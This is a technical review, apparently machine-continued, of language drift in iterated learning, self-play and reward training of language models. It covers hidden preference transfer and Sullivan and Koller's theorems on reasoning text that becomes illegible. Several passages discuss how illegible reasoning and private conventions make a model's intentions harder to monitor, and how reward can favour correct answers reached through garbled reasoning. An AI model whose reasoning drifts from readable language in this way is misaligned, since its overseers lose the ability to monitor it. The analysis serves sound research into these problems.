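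Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. A shared starting point wasn't strictly necessary but made a large difference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs raised the animal's probability above the highest value in any control run, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of runs did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Training on the teacher's full probabilities also transferred preferences more consistently than training on its text, much as copying the full distribution passed on more drift in the Lewis game.

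Vo and colleagues trained a model to prefer owls, then trained a chain of ten generations on number sequences alone. Each generation started from a fresh copy of the original model and learned from sequences produced by the generation before it. On questions about choosing an animal, the owl-trained model mentioned owls in every answer, the next generation in 56%, and the tenth in 21%, while the original model never mentioned them. These results average three chains, two of which the researchers chose because the teachers produced many usable number sequences, so the figures probably overstate how long a typical preference would last.

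The chain weakened the preference, as a filter would, but slowly. In SIL, the weights carried over between students may slow this weakening further, and each new teacher can relearn the convention from the game. Vo and colleagues suggest testing chains without a fresh start, where a trait might grow instead of fading.

### Which conventions should disappear

The evidence suggests that SIL should remove conventions that are hard for its student to learn and keep those that are easy. A convention is easy for a pretrained student to learn if it follows a simple rule or is close to what the student already does.

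| Private convention | How hard it is for the student | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A different nonsense string for each unfamiliar word | Hard, because it has to memorize each case | Disappears |
| A wrong word that the teacher uses only sometimes | Hard, because greedy labels rarely contain it | Disappears |
| One stock word for everything unfamiliar | Easy | Survives unless the reward penalizes the lost information |
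| Two words swapped in every message | Easy once the labels contain it, although the student has to unlearn the old use | Survives |
| A change that the messages don't show | Depends on the weights that teacher and student share | May survive |

The sample translations fit the predictions about unfamiliar words. Plain self-play produced varied nonsense, while SIL's sender used a stock word. However, the samples are only a few sentences.

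Researchers could test this directly in the Lewis game by training one teacher to swap words 21 and 22 in every message, and another to swap them only when the object's first property has the value 3. Both codes are unambiguous, so either allows a perfect task score. If ease of learning determines what survives, the conditional swap should disappear within a few generations and the universal swap should last. If greedy labels mainly determine what survives, both swaps should last, because each teacher would give its wrong word the highest probability.

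## Have these methods been carried over to large language models?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of SIL, or of S2P under that name, on a large language model. Lu and colleagues planned to try SIL on complex dialogue tasks, but their next paper on the method, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, used the translation game again. The nearest thing to a test on newer models comes from Noukhovitch and colleagues, who tried SIL with small transformers and found that it did worse than a fixed sender.

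Many developers nevertheless use steps that resemble parts of the two methods, mostly for reasons other than preventing language drift. S2P's summed loss is used under other names. For example, Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on worked examples and reward together. Methods related to SIL are harder to recognise because each keeps some of SIL's steps and changes others.

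### Imitation between rounds of reward training

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Developers often reward only the answer, because a program can check it. The working is then like the message in the Lewis game, since the reward depends on the question and the answer but not on the words in between. The same network is also both speaker and listener. It writes the working and then reads it to produce the answer, so training that changes how it writes can change how it reads to match.

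*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains a clear case of the resulting drift. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and the required format, using no human examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The training included a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps. Such a penalty slows drift but does not limit the total, because the reference drifts too.

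To make the final model, R1, more readable, DeepSeek trained it in five stages:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
2. Train it on reward. The reward now includes the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language.
3. Have the resulting model answer many questions several times. Keep the correct answers, and discard reasoning that mixes languages or contains long paragraphs or blocks of code.
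4. Fine-tune the original base model on the roughly 600,000 examples that remain, plus 200,000 on tasks such as writing and translation.
5. Train the new model on reward for another 1,700 steps.

Stages 2 to 4 of DeepSeek's training come close to one generation of SIL, with the reward-trained model as the teacher. But DeepSeek's student starts from the base model rather than the previous student, and DeepSeek filters the teacher's text for correctness and readability, which SIL doesn't do.

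DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model used the intended language less consistently as training went on, while with it consistency stayed stable. Mathematics scores were about the same with and without the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower with it. The reward depends only on which language the words belong to, so it would not detect a private convention in English. DeepSeek combined it with the conversational examples, the filter and the imitation stage, so R1's better readability can't be credited to imitation alone.

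*GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes a similar loop for agents that search the web and write code. Zhipu fine-tunes a model on starting examples, then trains it on reward until it reaches a set number of steps or stops improving. It then replaces the starting examples with the trained model's responses, fine-tunes a better model on them, and resumes reward training on harder tasks. Like SIL, this method alternates between reward and imitation. The description does not specify which weights the new model starts from, so on that point it could match either SIL or DeepSeek.

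Zhipu wanted to speed up training, since reward training on agent tasks is slow and imitation gives the next round a better start. It dealt with language problems in a separate final stage, by collecting prompts likely to trigger language mixing, repetition or formatting mistakes and penalising those faults directly. Such faults often appear in fewer than 1% of outputs, so penalising them in ordinary training is inefficient. Zhipu used no KL penalty for its reasoning tasks. *GLM-5* (2026) contrasts the earlier model's self-distillation with new algorithms that let agents learn continuously from long tasks, so Zhipu may already have stopped using the loop.

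R1 and GLM-4.5 went through more reward training after the imitation stage. SIL instead keeps the student sender, which has been trained only by imitation. When Lu and colleagues stopped SIL partway through the translation game and continued with plain self-play, the English began to deteriorate immediately. R1's last stage could have the same effect, although it is much shorter than R1-Zero's 10,400 steps and still includes the language reward.

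### Starting again from the original model

*STaR*, by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), is one precedent for DeepSeek's decision to fine-tune the base model again. They had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out reasoning for questions with known answers. They fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then used the new model to write reasoning for the next round. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there, then removed the answer from the prompt before training. After 16 rounds on addition problems, accuracy reached 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to answer without reasoning.

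STaR filters for correct answers instead of training a teacher on reward, and its teacher is the model from the previous round. Like SIL, STaR takes the most probable text from the teacher and trains the student on it by cross-entropy. Zelikman and colleagues restart from the original model each round to avoid overfitting.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) gives a reason more closely related to language drift. Its method, ReST-EM, fine-tunes the base model in every round to "minimize drift" from it, although drift here means any change that fits the model too closely to one task. ReST-EM is a variant of ReST, in which Gulcehre and colleagues fine-tuned the model from the previous round and added human-written outputs to the training data. ReST therefore resembles SIL with human examples in the imitation data, the variant called MixData that proved unstable in the translation game. ReST-EM also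 leaves out the human outputs, because they may not be the best ones to learn from and may be hard to get.

| Method | How the teacher improves on the student | What the student imitates | Where the student starts | Last step before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL | Reward training | Most probable messages, unfiltered | Previous student | Imitation (sender) |
| STaR | No separate training | Reasoning that led to correct answers | Original model | Imitation |
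| ReST-EM | No separate training | Answers that earned the reward | Original model | Imitation |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reward training | Correct and readable answers, plus other examples | Original model | Reward training |
| GLM-4.5 | Reward training | The teacher's responses | Not specified | Reward training |

Lu and colleagues found that the task score leveled off when they restarted every SIL student from the pretrained model. The methods in the table that restart do improve, and the length of the imitation phase probably explains much of the difference. A restarted student has to relearn everything from text, and SIL allowed 200 steps for this in the translation game. DeepSeek went through about 800,000 examples two or three times in batches of 128, or between 12,600 and 18,900 steps. STaR began with 40 steps but added 20% each round, so its sixteenth student trained for about 616. With more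 steps in every round, each student can learn more than the one before, which a fixed 200 steps doesn't allow.

SIL filters out drift by limiting the number of imitation steps. Long imitation removes that limit, so the drift has to be filtered out of the training text itself. STaR and ReST-EM keep samples with correct answers regardless of their language, so if a model reaches the right answer through garbled reasoning, they teach that reasoning to the next model. DeepSeek's readability filter removes such samples, at least when they have the faults it checks for.

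The ten-generation experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that restarting doesn't remove drift that has reached the text, either. There is some evidence, though, that a chain of models is often fairly stable when each is fine-tuned on text from its predecessor. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a persona or a belief, then fine-tuned a series of models in this way. They found that repeating the fine-tuning generally changed little further. In a chain like that, imitation would neither amplify a private convention nor remove it.

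### When the student becomes the next teacher

SIL carries weights from one generation to the next. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *ReSAIL* that this can have bad results for language-model agents. They studied agents that learn from their own attempts at household and crafting tasks in text-based environments. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also sees a summary of the attempt, including the outcome. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the summary. The updated student then acts in the environment, and a copy of it becomes the next teacher.

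The table shows success rates on unfamiliar household tasks for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, which succeeded 57.0% of the time before training. OEL and SDPO are existing self-distillation methods, and ReSAIL is an addition to them meant to prevent collapse. RFT fine-tunes the agent on its own successful attempts, without a teacher that has extra information.

| Method | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
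|---|---|---|---|
| OEL | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| SDPO | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1% | 73.2% | 75.3% |
| RFT | 60.4% | 61.2% | 63.8% |

OEL ended below its first-round score in all six combinations of two model sizes and three task sets, and SDPO did in five. The reported variation comes from sampling each trained model's actions three times, not from repeating the training, so any single result is weaker evidence than it looks. The overall pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.

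According to Jin and colleagues, part of the collapse happens because learning to act without the summary makes the student worse at using one, which it has to do as a teacher. In the 4-billion-parameter model, success with the summary available fell from 61.5% after the first round to 44.8% after the third. ReSAIL adds a KL penalty that keeps the student close to the teacher when both have the summary. It also trains the student only on the 5% of steps where the summary changes the teacher's predictions most. With the penalty, success with the summary rose from 58.9% to 70.3%.

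An ordinary KL penalty, applied without the summary, preserved the agent's own success on unfamiliar tasks almost as well as ReSAIL's version. After three rounds, the success rate was 65.9% with the ordinary penalty, 67.2% with ReSAIL's and 45.6% with no penalty. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping each student close to the model that began the round.

As in SIL, teacher and student start as copies, and the student's weights carry over to the next generation. The teacher's advantage has a different source, though. A SIL teacher relearns the task from reward in every generation, and it isn't given a summary, so it can't forget how to use one. Jin and colleagues' students also train differently, by matching the teacher's probabilities, and in the Lewis game, copying whole distributions passed on drift.

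RFT is closer to SIL's imitation step, and it did not collapse in the same way. Averaged over the six cases, it ended 1.5 percentage points above the untrained model, while OEL ended 5 points below. That is a small gain for three rounds of training, and RFT got worse on the crafting tasks with both model sizes. Jin and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who countered the decline by having students imitate the better-informed teacher's own successful attempts. Both results suggest that imitating selected text is more stable than matching probabilities, though neither study measured whether the language stayed human.

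### Human examples in self-play between language models

Language models that train together on games can drift for reasons unrelated to the reward. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on social dilemmas, where each player gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if they both do. In the runs that went badly, the probabilities used to compute the updates no longer matched the probabilities with which the model had generated its text. The faulty updates led to language drift, which often appeared as a failure to follow the required format. A remedy for private conventions would not address this cause.

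*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, the recent self-play method closest to S2P. One copy of a language model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another, the Solver, answers them. The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver succeeds half the time, and the Challenger loses reward for repeating itself. These questions have no answer key, so the Solver's reward on them depends on agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers.

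R-Few adds a small set of human examples to self-play, about 2,300 or 11,600 questions and answers (1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000). The Challenger's prompt includes zero to five of these examples each time it writes a question. The Solver trains only on questions of medium difficulty, both human and generated, with extra weight on the human ones. The comparison method, R-Zero, runs the same kind of self-play with no human examples.

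| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The scores are averages over nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. With the larger model, 5% of the human data was enough to match training on all of it.

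The human examples probably don't account for all of R-Few's gain over R-Zero, because R-Few also changes other things. On the mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 67.6 with R-Zero and 71.0 with R-Few. The R-Few score fell to 69.1 when Yu and colleagues removed either the selection of middling questions or the short supervised warm-up that taught the Challenger the required format. The comparison between 1% and 5% is better evidence of the examples' own effect, since the rest of the method stayed the same.

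R-Few uses human data throughout self-play, as S2P does, but it has no supervised loss on that data. The human examples influence the Challenger through its prompt and the Solver through its reward, so training does not directly raise the probability of human wording.

R-Few also targets a different kind of drift, in which questions become repetitive and the models reinforce their own mistakes. During R-Zero's first 50 steps, a measure of variety in the questions' wording fell from 35 to below 20. It later recovered, but only because the questions became far longer, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. With R-Few, variety and length both stayed stable. This is good evidence that a few human examples can stabilise what two models talk about, but not that their English would stay intelligible to people.

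### Can reasoning text drift without limit?

Sullivan and Koller address wording more directly. They point to illegible reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, and to a study by Jose (2025) in which removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. Text that people can't read can evidently still help the model, but it makes the model's intentions harder to monitor, which is Sullivan and Koller's main concern.

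They measure drift as KL(Q‖P), averaged over prompts, where Q is the human distribution over reasoning and answers and P is the model's. They then prove three theorems, assuming that texts have a maximum length and that Q and the trained models give every possible text a nonzero probability.

The first theorem concerns training that rewards only correct answers. For any starting model, there is a sequence of models whose reward never falls and whose drift grows without limit. Sullivan and Koller construct it by mixing the starting model with one that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. As the second model's share grows, the reward stays level or rises, and human reasoning becomes less and less probable.

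Suppose people use one wording for a step 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and both lead to the right answer, so the reward is the same for either. If the model uses the more common wording 10% of the time, its drift is 1.76. At 1% the drift is 3.82, at 0.1% it is 5.89, and each further tenfold drop adds about 2.1.

The second theorem says that supervised training on a fixed source of text does have a limit. Let D be the distribution of the training text. For a single prompt, the proof gives

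KL(Q‖P) ≤ KL(Q‖D) + r_max · KL(D‖P) + (r_max − r_min)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest values of Q(m)/D(m) over all texts m. The first term and the two ratios never change, because Q and D are fixed. Supervised training keeps the average of KL(D‖P) from rising above its starting value. Everything on the right is therefore bounded.

The theorem guarantees that drift stays finite, but the limit can be so high that it offers no practical protection. For example, the training text might be TED talks while the human text that matters is picture captions. If a ten-word caption uses words each three times as common in captions as in talks, Q(m)/D(m) is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, for that caption alone.

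The third theorem is the most pessimistic. For any cap on drift, a higher cap allows a higher maximum reward. The best possible model always gives the answer most likely to be correct and assigns zero probability to every other answer. Because people sometimes give those other answers, KL(Q‖P) is infinite for this model. Mixing any model under the cap with the best possible one raises its reward, so if it was already the best allowed, the mixture must exceed the cap.

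This proves less about readable reasoning than it may seem to. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as people do when they get it right. The model's drift is 0.14 if it is correct 99% of the time, 0.37 at 99.9%, and 0.60 at 99.99%. The drift goes to infinity as its accuracy approaches 100%, but very slowly, and only because the model makes fewer mistakes than people. If the divergence were reversed, as in the usual KL penalty, a model that is always correct would have only a small drift.

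Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. But they argue that on a problem people can't solve, human reasoning would lead to wrong answers, so a model that wrote such reasoning and then answered correctly must be using the words in a new sense. Their argument is persuasive for problems where people have no correct line of reasoning. Where some people do reason correctly, a model can earn more reward by writing like them more often, without changing what its words mean.

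Sullivan and Koller's theorem shows that a cap lowers reward, but not by how much. They did not measure the loss and list this among their limitations. The closest thing to a measurement here comes from DeepSeek's language reward, where the loss was slight. Sullivan and Koller cite it in support of their theorem, but note that mixing languages may not be real drift, since bilingual people do it too.

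### The experiment on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller then compared the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with written solutions. They trained three small base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) five times each on the written solutions and five times each on reward for correct answers.

To estimate drift, they cut each model's reasoning off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other small language models then read the partial reasoning, without the question, and tried to guess the first model's answer. If they guess well, the reasoning is legible. In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model under the same kind of training.

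The gaps in the table compare reward training with supervised training at similar accuracy. A negative gap means the reward-trained models' reasoning was harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After supervised training | After reward training | Gap with outside readers | Gap with readers from the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 32% | 23% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 2% | 24% | 12% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
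| Qwen | 41% | 63% | 79% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

Accuracy before training is based on each model's first answer, because base models tend to keep writing and invent more questions. Reward training made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma less legible and left Qwen's unchanged. Sullivan and Koller had predicted such a difference. They argue that drift appears when a model has to discover new behaviour, and Qwen could already solve many of the problems. By their estimate, about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer.

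The explanation is plausible, but testing three models isn't enough to establish it. Qwen differs from the other two in much besides its starting accuracy, and the experiment used a single dataset. The legibility score may also be affected by where a solution states its answer, since a reader can guess the answer more easily if it appears early. Part of the gap could therefore reflect how the models arrange their reasoning rather than what their words mean. Sullivan and Koller did check that the models depend on their reasoning, and found that substituting reasoning from a different question made a model much less likely to give its original answer.

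The published examples are milder than "it is camping camping". In one, a dog's grooming costs $100 before a discount, and the reward-trained Llama model writes "The cost of the dog is $100" before reaching the right price for the grooming. In another, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more. Gemma writes that Lily has 100 friends, adds 20, and arrives at the correct total of 120, so its answer receives the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning.

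The separate runs of Llama and Gemma also became harder for one another to read after reward training than after supervised training. This fits a 2020 finding by Lowe and colleagues that pairs of agents trained on the same captions developed their own conventions. It could make it harder to use one model to monitor another's reasoning.

### What the theorems mean for S2P and SIL

S2P's human examples are fixed, as the second theorem requires, but training on its summed loss, L_interactive + α · L_human, can raise the loss on human examples if the game loss falls enough to offset it. The theorem can be extended to this case if the summed loss never rises during training. L_human can then rise by at most the fall in L_interactive divided by α. For example, if the game loss starts at 40 and can't go below 0, the loss on human examples can rise by no more than 40 with α = 1, or 8 with α = 5.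 Drift under S2P's summed loss is therefore bounded too, and a higher α tightens the bound.

The alternating form of S2P has no such guarantee, because each run of self-play updates may raise the loss on human examples by any amount before the supervised updates resume. The argument also concerns the whole distribution of human text, and a model can perfectly fit a tiny sample of it, such as the ten labelled objects in the Lewis game, while drifting elsewhere.

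S2P's collapse after 150,000 steps of the translation game is compatible with the bound, which could be very loose because the human examples were TED talks and the messages were captions. The measure of drift is also a problem. KL(Q‖P) equals RealNLL apart from a constant, and S2P had the best RealNLL despite its collapse. S2P had therefore drifted least by Sullivan and Koller's definition, although a person reading its messages would not have judged it so.

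The bound on drift assumes a fixed D, so it does not cover SIL, even though SIL trains its student sender only by supervised learning. SIL's imitation target changes in every generation, and each new target comes from a teacher trained on reward alone, for which the first theorem allows unlimited drift. A student can therefore stay close to each of its teachers and still move arbitrarily far from human language over many generations.

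Greedy labels break another of the theorem's assumptions. They give every wording except the teacher's most probable one a probability of zero, so Q(m)/D(m) is infinite for any other wording that people use, and the theorem gives no bound even within a single generation. This matches SIL's poor RealNLL. In practice, SIL is protected because a student with a good starting point takes only a few steps toward each target, which the theorems don't cover.

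SSIL limits how far each teacher can drift because the teacher trains on the S2P loss. But that limit depends on the student the teacher was copied from, and the student's fit to human text can worsen during imitation. Limiting drift across all generations would require a fixed reference in each one, such as an unchanging readability filter or a student that always restarts from the same model and sees some of the same human text.
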